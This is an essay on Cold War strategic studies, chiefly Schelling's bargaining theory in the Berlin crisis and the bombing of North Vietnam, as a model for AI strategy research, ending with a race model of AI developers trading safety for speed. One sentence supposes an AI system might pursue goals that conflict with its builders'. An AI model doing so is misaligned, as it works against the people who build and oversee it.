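# Cold War Strategic Studies as a Model for AI Strategy Research

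## What AI strategists borrow from the Cold War

Strategic studies is the study of how states use, threaten and limit force. Its best-known branch is the theory of nuclear weapons that a small group of civilians, mostly American scholars and analysts, began to build in 1946. Researchers who study how states and companies should act as artificial intelligence (AI) grows more capable now borrow that group's ideas about deterrence and its techniques for thinking about the future. Many also want to advise governments, as the nuclear strategists did.

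### The nuclear strategists

The strategists had almost no evidence about nuclear war. The United States had used two atomic bombs, both in August 1945, against an enemy that was close to defeat and had no atomic bombs of its own. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and nobody has since. Officers usually plan with the last war in mind, but in *Implications for Military Policy*, Bernard Brodie (1946) told American commanders to be ready to dismiss the lessons of the Second World War as "possibly irrelevant".

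Brodie wrote that essay at Yale. He was on the senior staff of the RAND Corporation from 1951 to 1966, according to INFORMS's *Bernard Brodie at RAND*. RAND was a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that did contract work for the Air Force. American Heritage describes a guarded building with equations on the blackboards and war games in the basement, where analysts spent their days talking, exchanging memos and thinking up new ideas about nuclear war. Albert Wohlstetter studied there whether American bombers could survive a surprise attack. Herman Kahn spent eleven years on the relation between weapons and strategy, and also consulted for the Atomic Energy Commission. Thomas Schelling, an economist who moved between RAND and Harvard, developed a theory of bargaining and commitment. The field still had gaps. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that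 novelists had been more explicit in print than the analysts about how an accidental war might start.

This work was new for civilians. Scientists had helped commanders during the Second World War, but mostly with narrow questions, such as which formation bombers should fly in to lose the fewest planes. After the war, civilians took on the larger questions of which forces to buy and what those forces were for. These civilian advisers on military strategy came to be called defense intellectuals. One of them was Alain Enthoven, an economist who, according to American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, left RAND in 1960 and went to the Pentagon the next year to advise Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. Time's *The Whizziest Kid* profiled him at 32 and joked about how angry he made generals and admirals. Their anger is easy to understand, but their experience counted for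 less than usual in planning for nuclear war, since none of them had fought one.

### The basic concepts

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a penalty that outweighs the gain. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had called the atomic bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. A state gains little by destroying its rival's cities if it then loses its own. Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, or even the belief in one. He concluded that the main purpose of the armed forces was now to avert wars, and that the first step was to make sure the country could retaliate.

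Wohlstetter (1958) showed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that owning a few bombs was not enough to deter an attack, contrary to what many people thought. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter asked how many of the ten bombers would survive if the enemy struck first. He estimated that even if the Air Force spread them over ten sites and gave them very strong shelters, any given bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

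Survival is also only one of six hurdles on his list. A force must first operate in peacetime within a budget and without too many accidents. It must then survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defenses and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The losses compound, so if four bombers in five get past each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third of the force destroys its targets. A secure second-strike force is one that can still do unacceptable damage after all these losses.

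Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, though strategists have never agreed on an exact definition. Suppose two rivals keep all their missiles on open ground at known sites. Each could lose them all in a surprise attack, so each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if neither wants war. If both move their missiles to submarines that the other cannot find, that reason mostly goes away. In a passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wohlstetter warned that a force able to blunt an enemy's attack might suggest an intent to strike first, unless its owner also had a very strong second strike. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point considers whether advanced AI could undermine stability by making submarines visible, and concludes that AI would probably help those who hide as well as those who search.

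Systems analysis is RAND's method of comparing whole policies by cost and effect under many assumptions about the enemy and the future. Automatic Ballpoint's *What is "Systems Analysis"?* (2016) quotes at length a simple example from Brodie's book *Strategy in the Missile Age*. Bomber A is slow and has a range of 6,000 miles. Bomber B can dash at twice the speed of sound, has a range of 4,000 miles and costs about two-thirds as much. The analyst fixes a job, such as destroying three hundred targets, and asks which plane does it for less money. Bomber A needs refueling only on the way home. Bomber B probably needs it in both directions, so it requires more tanker aircraft, which makes the whole system more expensive even though the plane itself is cheaper. The analyst then has to ask what B's speed is worth in combat, which depends on what the enemy builds. Speed may help a lot against fighters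 but rather little against missiles, and B might outrun the decoys meant to protect it.

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared ways of basing the American bomber force by how far each base was from its targets, its supplies and the places from which the enemy could attack it. It then traced how those distances affected costs, losses in the air and losses on the ground.

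RAND's researchers were fairly frank about the weak points of systems analysis. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, the economist Charles Hitch (1955) warned against building a plan on best guesses. If a plan depends on ten independent guesses and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent. Analysts could not compute every possible future either, since ten variables with four possible values each already give over a million cases. They had to decide what to leave out, largely by judgment, and Hitch thought that this was where most failed analyses went wrong. His remedy was to look for a policy that does well under many assumptions, such as a bomber force that normally uses overseas bases but can still fight without them. *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964) collected RAND lectures that taught decision-makers both the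 uses and the possible abuses of such analysis.

### Why AI researchers look back

AI strategy research is the study of how states, companies and institutions should act as AI grows more capable. Its long-range branch is sometimes called macrostrategy. Typical questions are whether competing developers will neglect safety, how one government could tell what another has built, and who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Much of the early work came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of it. Harvard's Belfer Center and RAND itself have also published in the field.

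Somewhat like Brodie in 1946, these researchers want to give advice before the decisive events occur, because advice that comes afterwards may be useless. They have more to observe than he did, since millions of people already use weaker AI systems, but nobody has seen how states behave when one of them is about to build a superintelligence. They can draw on the many arguments nuclear strategists have already developed about such situations. The Modern War Institute essay claims that nothing else in strategic studies quite rivals nuclear deterrence theory in richness on subjects like mutual vulnerability and escalation, and recommends reading it with discernment. András Szalai (2014) found that strategists had already applied the same ideas to drones, terrorism and cyberattacks, and had carried over the biases built into them.

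AI researchers borrow theories, methods and a role from Cold War strategists. The theories include Schelling's work on commitment and the logic of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted the logic of deterrence into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states can deter each other from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such bid. The methods include systems analysis, polls of experts, written scenarios and games in which players act as governments. AI researchers also take on the role of the outside expert who advises the state.

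Copying nuclear institutions is different from borrowing theory and method, and it can fail for different reasons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) gives several examples of proposed institutions: an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material; a government project like the one that built the first atomic bomb; and a shared laboratory like CERN, the European physics center. Someone who proposes an IAEA for AI has to show that inspectors would find something they could monitor, while someone who runs a game about an AI crisis needs some reason to think that the players behave as real officials would.

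### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Hatz, of Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly used nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

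She sorts the 43 into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology. Here Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will leave them time for it at the end.

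The second area, international security, covers rivalry, deterrence and plans such as Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which member states regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict non-members' access to key inputs. The third area is international institutions and agreements, where most of the argument is about verification. Mauricio Baker, one of the more hopeful writers on the subject, thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulty of verification to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled, if they focus on computer chips and others develop the necessary methods in time. The last area is domestic safety regulation, which draws lessons from nuclear power on accident reports, liability and requiring developers to show that risks stay below a set threshold.

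Hatz's main finding is that the analogy is useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ a lot. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a rivalry and saying exactly how it differs from the nuclear one. It also supplies warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. As Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues read it, the plan failed partly because the Soviet Union saw an attempt to cement American dominance, so a plan for AI that locks in one country's lead will probably look unfair to its rivals too. Finally, the analogy makes bold options easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed that nations give up control of the most dangerous technology they had.

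This is a pretty good answer to critics who reject the comparison just because AI is not a bomb, but it supports less than it may seem to. Hatz selected works by people who had already decided that the nuclear case was worth using, so it is no surprise that they found uses for it. Her review shows what the analogy is used for, but not how often the resulting advice is right. Borrowing a concept also seems to require more similarity between the two cases than borrowing a warning does. Brodie's case for deterrence assumed that the victim would know who had attacked, and he thought the contrary "almost too preposterous to be worth answering". Anyone who applies deterrence to AI has to check whether that assumption still holds.

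### Where the comparison strains

Critics most often point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Hatz reports that scholars therefore tend to avoid calling the whole AI competition an arms race. Restraint also requires a greater sacrifice with AI, because a state that holds it back gives up gains in medicine and productivity as well as weapons.

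The scientists of the Manhattan Project worked in isolation under state control, but private companies lead AI development, and some publish their models for anyone to use. A theory that treats two governments as the only players therefore leaves out some of the decision-makers.

AI software is hard to monitor, so many authors want to track advanced chips instead, as inspectors track uranium. Chips are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. But unlike uranium, they give off no radiation that inspectors could detect. There is also no direct nuclear parallel to releasing a trained model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), which lets others use the model without repeating the training.

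The Modern War Institute essay adds the problem of knowing when a rival has built superintelligence. The United States discovered the first Soviet atomic test because paper filters on weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles, and even then some senior officials did not want to believe it. No comparable detection method exists for superintelligence, and people may recognize it only gradually. Its effects may also arrive slowly, as those of electricity did. Unlike a bomb, an AI system might also pursue goals that conflict with those of the people who built it.

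AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to give governments a shared sense of danger, and experts still disagree about the risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* disputes even the picture of a sudden catastrophe, and suggests that nuclear winter, in which damage spreads slowly and uncertainly through global systems, is a better comparison than nuclear war.

These differences weaken some kinds of borrowing more than others. The difficulty of seeing what a rival has built matters most for deterrence theory and inspection agencies. Private development complicates the adviser's role, because RAND's analysts could work for one government department, while an AI adviser may need to persuade several companies as well. Scenarios and games are less affected, since they can include companies and hidden progress.

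### How to judge the original

Even a perfect analogy would be of little use if the Cold War strategists had reasoned badly or been ignored, and historians disagree about how well they did. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) accepts the central claim of the leading school of nuclear theory, that hardly any political aim was worth a thermonuclear war, but argues that the theory failed to predict or explain important parts of American nuclear policy. *Casting the atomic canon* (Egeland, Fraise and Taha, 2021) argues that scholars have too readily treated claims about the effects of nuclear threats as self-evident and paid too little attention to the interests behind those claims.

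So there are four questions to ask of each case, whether it comes from the Cold War or from AI:

- Was the reasoning sound, given what its authors could have known?
- Did it match what happened?
- Did it change what governments or companies decided?
- Were those changes for the better?

The answers to these questions can differ. Wohlstetter's argument about surviving a first strike is hard to fault as logic, yet American and Soviet strategists worried for years about a surprise attack out of the blue that neither side seems to have seriously considered launching, as Egeland and colleagues note from the standard history of the field. Being right also doesn't guarantee an adviser influence, and wrong advice can be very persuasive. The last question is the hardest, because the strategists may not deserve credit for the absence of nuclear war since 1945. The same history concedes that the world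 survived several close calls "as much by good luck as by good management".

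## Schelling's theory of bargaining in Berlin and Vietnam

Thomas Schelling set out his theory of conflict in three books: *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which he wrote with Morton Halperin, and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wanted to know how adversaries influence each other's choices when neither can take what it wants without intolerable losses. American officials faced this problem in the Berlin crisis of 1961 and in the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965. Researchers can therefore compare his theory with events, which is rarely possible in nuclear strategy.

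Before he turned to strategy, Schelling had worked on the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe. According to Military Strategy Magazine, he had no military experience, because the Army and the Navy had both rejected him as physically unfit. Bernard Brodie read one of Schelling's early articles before publication and was unimpressed, replying that he himself had addressed many of the same issues years before. But Schelling's aim was broader than nuclear policy. In a later preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled hoping to help found a field that people then called the theory of bargaining, of conflict or of strategy.

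### Conflict as bargaining

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Schelling thought all-out war was like this but most conflicts were not, since even bitter enemies usually share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes, which gives them something to bargain over. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, describes diplomacy as a search for outcomes that neither side finds ideal but both prefer to some of the alternatives. Schelling thought limited war worked in much the same way. The two sides bargain over which weapons to use, who may join the fighting and how it will end. They conduct much of this bargaining without meeting, through what they do and refrain from doing.

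Schelling argued that enemies can agree without talking by settling on a focal point, a solution that each side picks because it expects the other to pick it too. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice is inherently better than the alternatives, but both stand out. Limits in war can work the same way. "No nuclear weapons" is a limit that both sides can recognize, while "only a few small nuclear weapons" leaves them to guess how many and how small.

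A commitment binds one's own future choices to make a threat or promise believable. In bargaining, it can therefore help to have fewer options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will stand and fight. Schelling thought that the small Western garrison in West Berlin served a similar purpose. It could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but a president would have found it very hard to do nothing after thousands of American soldiers had died there. Commitments are dangerous because both sides may make them at the same time, leaving neither able to back down.

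Compellence is Schelling's word for using threats or limited harm to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. A state can deter an opponent by drawing a line and waiting, but to compel one it usually has to start hurting the opponent and continue until the opponent acts. Schelling distinguished this from brute force using the American campaigns against the Comanche. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding some villages to make the others behave was coercion, even if the suffering looked the same. Coercion works through the threat of more pain, so a coercer wants to keep most of its power in reserve.

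*Military Strategy Magazine* draws five conditions for coercion from *Arms and Influence*. There must be room for compromise. The harm must clearly outweigh what the opponent gains by holding out. The opponent must believe the threat, believe that the pain will stop if it complies, and have a definite deadline that it can meet.

In *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling and Halperin argued that the superpowers could cooperate on weapons without first becoming friends, because both wanted to avoid a war neither intended, limit the damage if war came, and spend less on preparing for it. They also thought unstable forces were dangerous in themselves. Copies reached members of the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration.

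### The threat that leaves something to chance

Nuclear weapons made it much harder to threaten war credibly, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schelling's best-known idea was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. He compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper, on which two climbers are roped together. One climber can pressure the other without threatening to jump, by moving to where the footing is worse, which puts both in more danger of falling.

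Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war. A defender holds something it values at 10, and a challenger who wants it values it at 4. If the defender threatens certain war, the challenger has no reason to believe it, because the defender would lose 100 to keep something worth 10.

Now suppose the defender can do something that creates a 5 percent chance of war, such as sending a convoy through a disputed checkpoint. A 5 percent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 5 for each side. The defender will accept that loss to keep something worth 10, but the challenger won't accept it to get something worth 4, so the challenger backs down. The threat is credible because the defender would rather run this risk than back down, even though it would back down rather than start a war. Each side will accept a risk of war up to its stake divided by the loss from war, which is 10 percent for the defender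 and 4 percent for the challenger. The defender prevails at any risk between those two figures.

If the challenger values the stake at 8, a 5 percent risk won't make it retreat. The defender needs a risk above 8 percent but below 10, but it can only guess what the stake is worth to the challenger. Suppose it still believes the figure is 4. It creates a 5 percent risk, expecting a retreat, but the challenger stays put. The defender tries 7 percent, then 9, and at 9 the challenger retreats. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to war is 1 − (0.95 × 0.93 × 0.91), or about 20 percent. That is an expected loss of 20 over something worth 10. The defender would never have accepted this at the start, but each step looked worth taking at the time because the earlier risks had already passed.

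The challenger is guessing too. If it thinks the stake is worth only 6 to the defender, it will hold on, hoping the defender gives up first. Schelling understood that each side's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Asked why anyone concedes, he answered, "Because he thinks the other will not." Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares, which makes the guesses less accurate. The example also assumes that a government can set the risk of war at 5 percent rather than 15, and no government knows how to do that.

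### The Berlin memo

West Berlin lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and Soviet and East German forces around it far outnumbered the Western troops. From late 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in the city. President John F. Kennedy met him in Vienna in June 1961 and left expecting a crisis.

Kennedy had asked Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, to study the Berlin problem. *Report by Dean Acheson* called the dispute a test of resolve between the two superpowers, with the whole American position in the world at stake. He thought that trying to negotiate before this conflict of wills was over would be worse than a waste of time. In effect, he was arguing that the United States had far more at stake in West Berlin than the city itself, because allies and enemies would draw conclusions from how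 the United States behaved there.

In his memo "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", dated 5 July 1961, Schelling advised Kennedy on what to do if the Soviets closed the roads to West Berlin. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, Schelling wanted Kennedy to send a small force down the autobahn and, if it met resistance, to use what Schelling called "nuclears" while sending messages to Soviet leaders and showing restraint.

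In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) quotes the memo at length and explains how Schelling ruled out the usual options. The Soviets would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear attack. It was hard to imagine the United States stopping after it had lost a conventional battle. Using nuclear weapons to win the local battle made little sense, because the fighting would either pause or grow into general war. Schelling concluded that any nuclear use should serve as a signal. Planners should choose weapons and targets to show Soviet leaders American resolve and the danger of going on, and "destroying the target is incidental". Success would depend on how well the United States managed the level of risk.

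Kennedy received the memo at his family's house in Hyannis Port over the weekend of 21 July. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted on it that it had made a "deep impression" on Kennedy. The note shows that Kennedy took the memo seriously, but not that he agreed with it, since a memo can also make a deep impression by alarming its reader. People often cite the note as proof of Schelling's influence, and Gavin, interviewed in Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, imagines that Kennedy thought the advice was "really nuts", but both readings are guesses.

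Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, raised the most damaging objection. In a 1983 interview that Gavin quotes, he called the whole idea "a mug's game" and asked what the other side would do after a demonstration shot. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. Eventually, he argued, someone would decide that signals were irrelevant and that the real advantage lay in striking first with everything.

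Nitze had made much the same argument to Kennedy at the White House on 10 October 1961. Kennedy asked whether the United States could use nuclear weapons selectively or on a limited tactical scale without ending up in general nuclear war. Nitze replied that limited use would greatly increase the Soviet temptation to launch a strategic strike. If the United States was going to use nuclear weapons at all, he said, it should seriously consider a large first strike of its own, after which it might in some sense win. McNamara, Nitze's boss, disagreed in front of the president.

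Nitze's alternative was at least as frightening as Schelling's, but he had found a real gap in Schelling's argument. In the example, a 5 percent risk is equally bad for both sides, and neither gains by acting first. In 1961 the United States had a large nuclear advantage, and the Soviets knew it. If they saw one nuclear explosion, they had to decide whether it was a signal or the start of an attack that would destroy their forces on the ground. Schelling's advice suited a more stable nuclear balance than the one Kennedy faced, because such a signal is safer when both sides have a secure second strike, and in 1961 at least one side did not trust that it had one.

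Some of his approach did survive on paper. Nitze's office had produced a plan nicknamed "Poodle Blanket", which the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961* describes as four scenarios that gradually rose from small conventional actions to nuclear war. Nitze recalled that the possible moves multiplied as they do in chess. Kennedy approved the approach on 23 October in a directive that ran from a naval blockade through selective nuclear strikes to general war. It is unclear whether the selective strikes came from Schelling's memo. Commanders also found them hard to plan. In the official record, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962*, NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, complains that the guidance was ambiguous, contradictory and full of jargon, and that he could not base instructions to his planners on it.

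Nobody tried the signal. On 13 August the East Germans began to close the border inside Berlin, which stopped their own citizens from fleeing but left Western access to the city open. Schelling had not planned for this move. On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a treaty. Nitze believed that American nuclear superiority had forced him to back down, but as *America's Cold Warrior* points out, that superiority had been much the same in 1958, when Khrushchev started the crisis. Gavin gives more weight to a political settlement that took shape by 1963, in which the United States committed to keeping West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin.

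If Gavin is right, the Soviets acted over Berlin partly because they feared a nuclear-armed West Germany and partly because East Germany was losing its people. Americans who saw the crisis only as a test of their resolve would have put Khrushchev's stake at 4 when it may have been closer to 8.

The Nixon administration did send a nuclear signal during the 1973 Middle East war, when it put American forces on nuclear alert. Gavin says in the interview that, judging from Soviet records, Moscow did not pick up the message.

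### Bombing North Vietnam

The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam, Operation Rolling Thunder, in March 1965. By then the government of South Vietnam was close to collapse, as the American ambassador had warned in January. Officials in Washington saw the government in Hanoi as the main force behind the insurgency in the South.

John McNaughton, who held the Pentagon post that Nitze had held during the Berlin crisis, helped plan the campaign. He was Schelling's friend and, in Gavin's words, his protégé. *Military Strategy Magazine* reports that Schelling also advised him on Vietnam. Under the method, which officials called graduated pressure, American planes would begin with limited attacks and increase them step by step. At each step, Hanoi was supposed to see that worse was coming and that it could stop the bombing by ending its support for the war in the South. Planners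 would spare the most valuable targets because they expected the threat of destroying them to be more useful than destroying them.

*Rolling Thunder 1965* (Drew 1986), a study for the Air Force, shows how unusual this aim was for the people who had to carry it out. American air doctrine assumed that bombers would destroy an industrial enemy's ability to fight. McNamara instead asked the American commander in Vietnam how many more troops it would take to convince the enemy that it could not win. The campaign also had a more traditional purpose. It was meant to slow the movement of men and supplies into the South as well as to push Hanoi into negotiations (Kort 2017, *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*).

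Rolling Thunder neither got Hanoi to negotiate nor stopped the infiltration. The bombing went on until November 1968, with seven major halts and several smaller ones, and American and allied aircraft dropped about 880,000 tons of bombs on North Vietnam over the whole war. When Hanoi did not respond as Washington had hoped, the United States sent more and more ground troops to the South. Officials had had some warning. They had rehearsed such a campaign in the Sigma war games of 1964, and in January of that year the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had told McNamara that graduated pressure could not succeed.

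Historians agree that the campaign failed but disagree about why. On the orthodox view, as Kort describes it, North Vietnam was a poor target because it had little industry, got its weapons from the Soviet Union and China, and was too determined to give in. Revisionists reply that this dependence on imports was a weakness, and that mining the ports and cutting the railways early could have crippled the war effort had President Lyndon Johnson's restrictions not prevented such attacks. Drew is sceptical of the military's complaint that civilians held it back, and suggests that the heavier bombing it wanted might not have changed the result.

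Heavier bombing would not have solved the problems with the signal itself. The political science blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) objected that Schelling treated the messages sent by force as fairly clear. Washington might bomb a quarter of Hanoi and spare the rest to show both strength and restraint, but a bombing campaign reaches many people with different interests and can strengthen some of them against others. The theory assumes here that a state is a unitary rational actor, meaning that it chooses the best means to consistent ends as a single person would. The bombing halts made the signal even less clear, because an observer in Hanoi could read a pause as an offer or as a sign that Washington was losing its nerve.

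Schelling later said of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, that "they weren't rational", since the Americans had wanted to show that they could tolerate more pain. That conclusion conflicts with his own theory, under which a movement that values victory at 200 should keep fighting if the bombing does it 100 in harm. A better explanation is that Washington misjudged which side cared more about the outcome. Hanoi wanted to unite the country, while the United States wanted to protect its credibility and an ally that had had seven governments in 1964 alone.

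### How far Schelling was responsible

The journalist Fred Kaplan made the best-known case against Schelling in his book *The Wizards of Armageddon* and again in *Slate* in 2005, soon after Schelling won the Nobel prize in economics. In Kaplan's account, McNaughton went to Schelling before the bombing began and asked what the United States could make Hanoi do, and how it would know that Hanoi had done it. The two men talked for more than an hour and found no good answer. Schelling did advise that the bombing should last no more than three weeks, because if it had not worked by then it never would.

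Kaplan's account, if accurate, is damaging because the leading theorist of coercion could not say how to coerce a particular government in a particular war. But it also helps Schelling, because he apparently set a limit that the administration exceeded by more than three years. Robert Dodge, Schelling's biographer, vigorously disputes the account, and Schelling said that his theories had never directly influenced American policy in the Cold War. *Military Strategy Magazine* calls the full extent of his involvement unclear and says only that his ideas presumably shaped what McNaughton expected. Gavin goes further, citing Kaplan and the historian Lawrence Freedman's article *Vietnam and the Disillusioned Strategist* (1996). He writes that the Johnson administration used Schelling's belief in measured bombing and that the theory helped inspire one of the most tragic operations in American history.

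Johnson had other reasons for going slowly, which gives Schelling's defenders a good argument. He wanted to win the 1964 election as the moderate candidate and then protect his domestic program. He also feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea, and that the Soviet Union might follow. Kort attributes graduated pressure to McNamara. Johnson's concerns could easily have led to limited bombing that grew month by month even if *The Strategy of Conflict* had never appeared.

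Rolling Thunder also did not meet several of Schelling's conditions for coercion. There was little room for compromise between uniting Vietnam and keeping it divided, the pain of the bombing did not exceed what Hanoi hoped to gain, and a campaign of more than three years with repeated halts hardly set a clear deadline. But this only partly defends Schelling, because he published *Arms and Influence* in 1966, a year into the bombing, and did not treat the campaign there as a misuse of his ideas. Gavin quotes a passage in which Schelling considered what a similar campaign against China would require. He thought the United States would probably consider low-yield nuclear weapons, partly because it might need them to convince the Chinese that it was serious.

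Johnson and McNamara chose the bombing, mostly for reasons of their own, so the charge that Schelling caused it is too strong. But his language made the choice look more like a technique than it was. Officials could describe their uncertainty about what to bomb and why as a careful increase in pressure, and the theory gave them no way to notice that they had misjudged how much Hanoi would bear. If the bombing had not worked yet, they could think that the next step might be enough, which is how the defender in the example ended up running a 20 percent risk.

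### Stability and coercion together

Gavin's larger complaint is that Schelling had two conflicting aims. In *Strategy and Arms Control* he wanted to reduce the danger of war by having both superpowers accept that neither could escape the other's retaliation. In the other two books he advised governments to create danger and exploit it. Gavin finds little that was stabilizing in the Berlin memo, which came out in the same year as the arms control book, and no evidence that Schelling really grappled with the tension. He also thinks Schelling misread history, especially the outbreak of war in 1914, though whether wars start by accident is a separate dispute.

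The historian Marc Trachtenberg found a "basic tension" in the work of all the leading strategists of the period, including Schelling. They agreed that all-out war had become absurd once both sides had thermonuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Yet, often at the same time, they were fascinated by the idea that a state could use the threat of nuclear war for political purposes well beyond deterring nuclear attack.

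The best reply is that the United States had allies. Deterring an attack on American territory would not have taken much, and a country protecting only itself could have accepted mutual vulnerability. But American presidents had also promised to defend Western Europe against larger conventional forces. Wohlstetter said later that the American strategic force "was not designed to deter an attack on the United States" but to deter or fight a war in Europe. The historian James Cameron similarly argues that keeping some nuclear advantage over the Soviets reassured nervous allies, although it ran against the stability that Schelling recommended. If West Germans had stopped believing the American promise, they might have built their own bomb, which could have started the war everyone wanted to avoid. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who interviewed Gavin for the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests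 that policymakers often pursue both stability and superiority because they take the risk seriously but are also responsible for finding some advantage.

Gavin accepts most of this and supplies much of the evidence for it, but he argues that it makes the problem worse. If the United States needed stability with Moscow and also needed its threats to protect Bonn, no arrangement of weapons could fully provide both. He sees the 1963 settlement as proof that the solution had to be mainly political. The settlement came while the United States still had a large nuclear advantage, so the balance was unstable by the strategists' own standard. Relations worsened again in the 1970s, after the two sides had signed the 1972 treaties on missiles and missile defenses.

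The two goals are probably more compatible than Gavin allows. Schelling's kind of threat needs some risk of war, but it doesn't need forces that reward whoever fires first. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, a confrontation over a city can be dangerous without giving either side a reason to launch everything at once. Secure forces would therefore have answered part of Nitze's objection, but somebody would still have had to stop after the third, sixth or twelfth weapon, and Schelling never explained convincingly who would stop or why. Secure forces may also make governments bolder in smaller disputes, an effect strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

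Gavin wrote the article partly for people who now apply the idea of stability to AI and other new military technologies. He advises them to consider both the balance between the great powers and the spread of a technology to other states and groups, since steps that help with one can harm the other. For example, an agreement between the United States and China to stay level in military AI might make them fear each other less, but it might also worry American allies who had counted on an American lead and give them a reason to build more military AI of their own.

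## Race models and pledges of restraint among AI developers

Schelling's point that enemies have some interests in common also applies to the companies and states that develop AI. If careful work is slower, each developer has a reason to neglect safety for fear of losing to a less careful rival, even though all of them would prefer that everyone be careful. Since 2013 several groups have modeled this problem mathematically. Their models assume that there is a race, which is open to dispute. In 2026 companies and governments made a series of promises about restraint and outside checks, so researchers can now compare the models with what developers did.

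### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. It assumes this AI would be extremely powerful, so each team badly wants to finish first.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a weaker team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.7. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so the chance of disaster in this example is 70 percent.

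A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, also matters because skimping on safety can add at most 1 to a team's score. That can make up for a relatively large gap in skill when µ is small, but not when µ is large.

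Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium in three cases, which differ in what the teams know. At a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams lowers its safety, *s*, by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the 1/*n* of the time it would have won anyway, it now faces an extra ε risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), and if that comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, two teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero, but with five teams safety falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent.

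If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take fewer safety precautions because they are unlikely to win otherwise. With two teams and the same values of *e* and µ, each team sets its safety at half its capability, and the overall risk is 33 percent.

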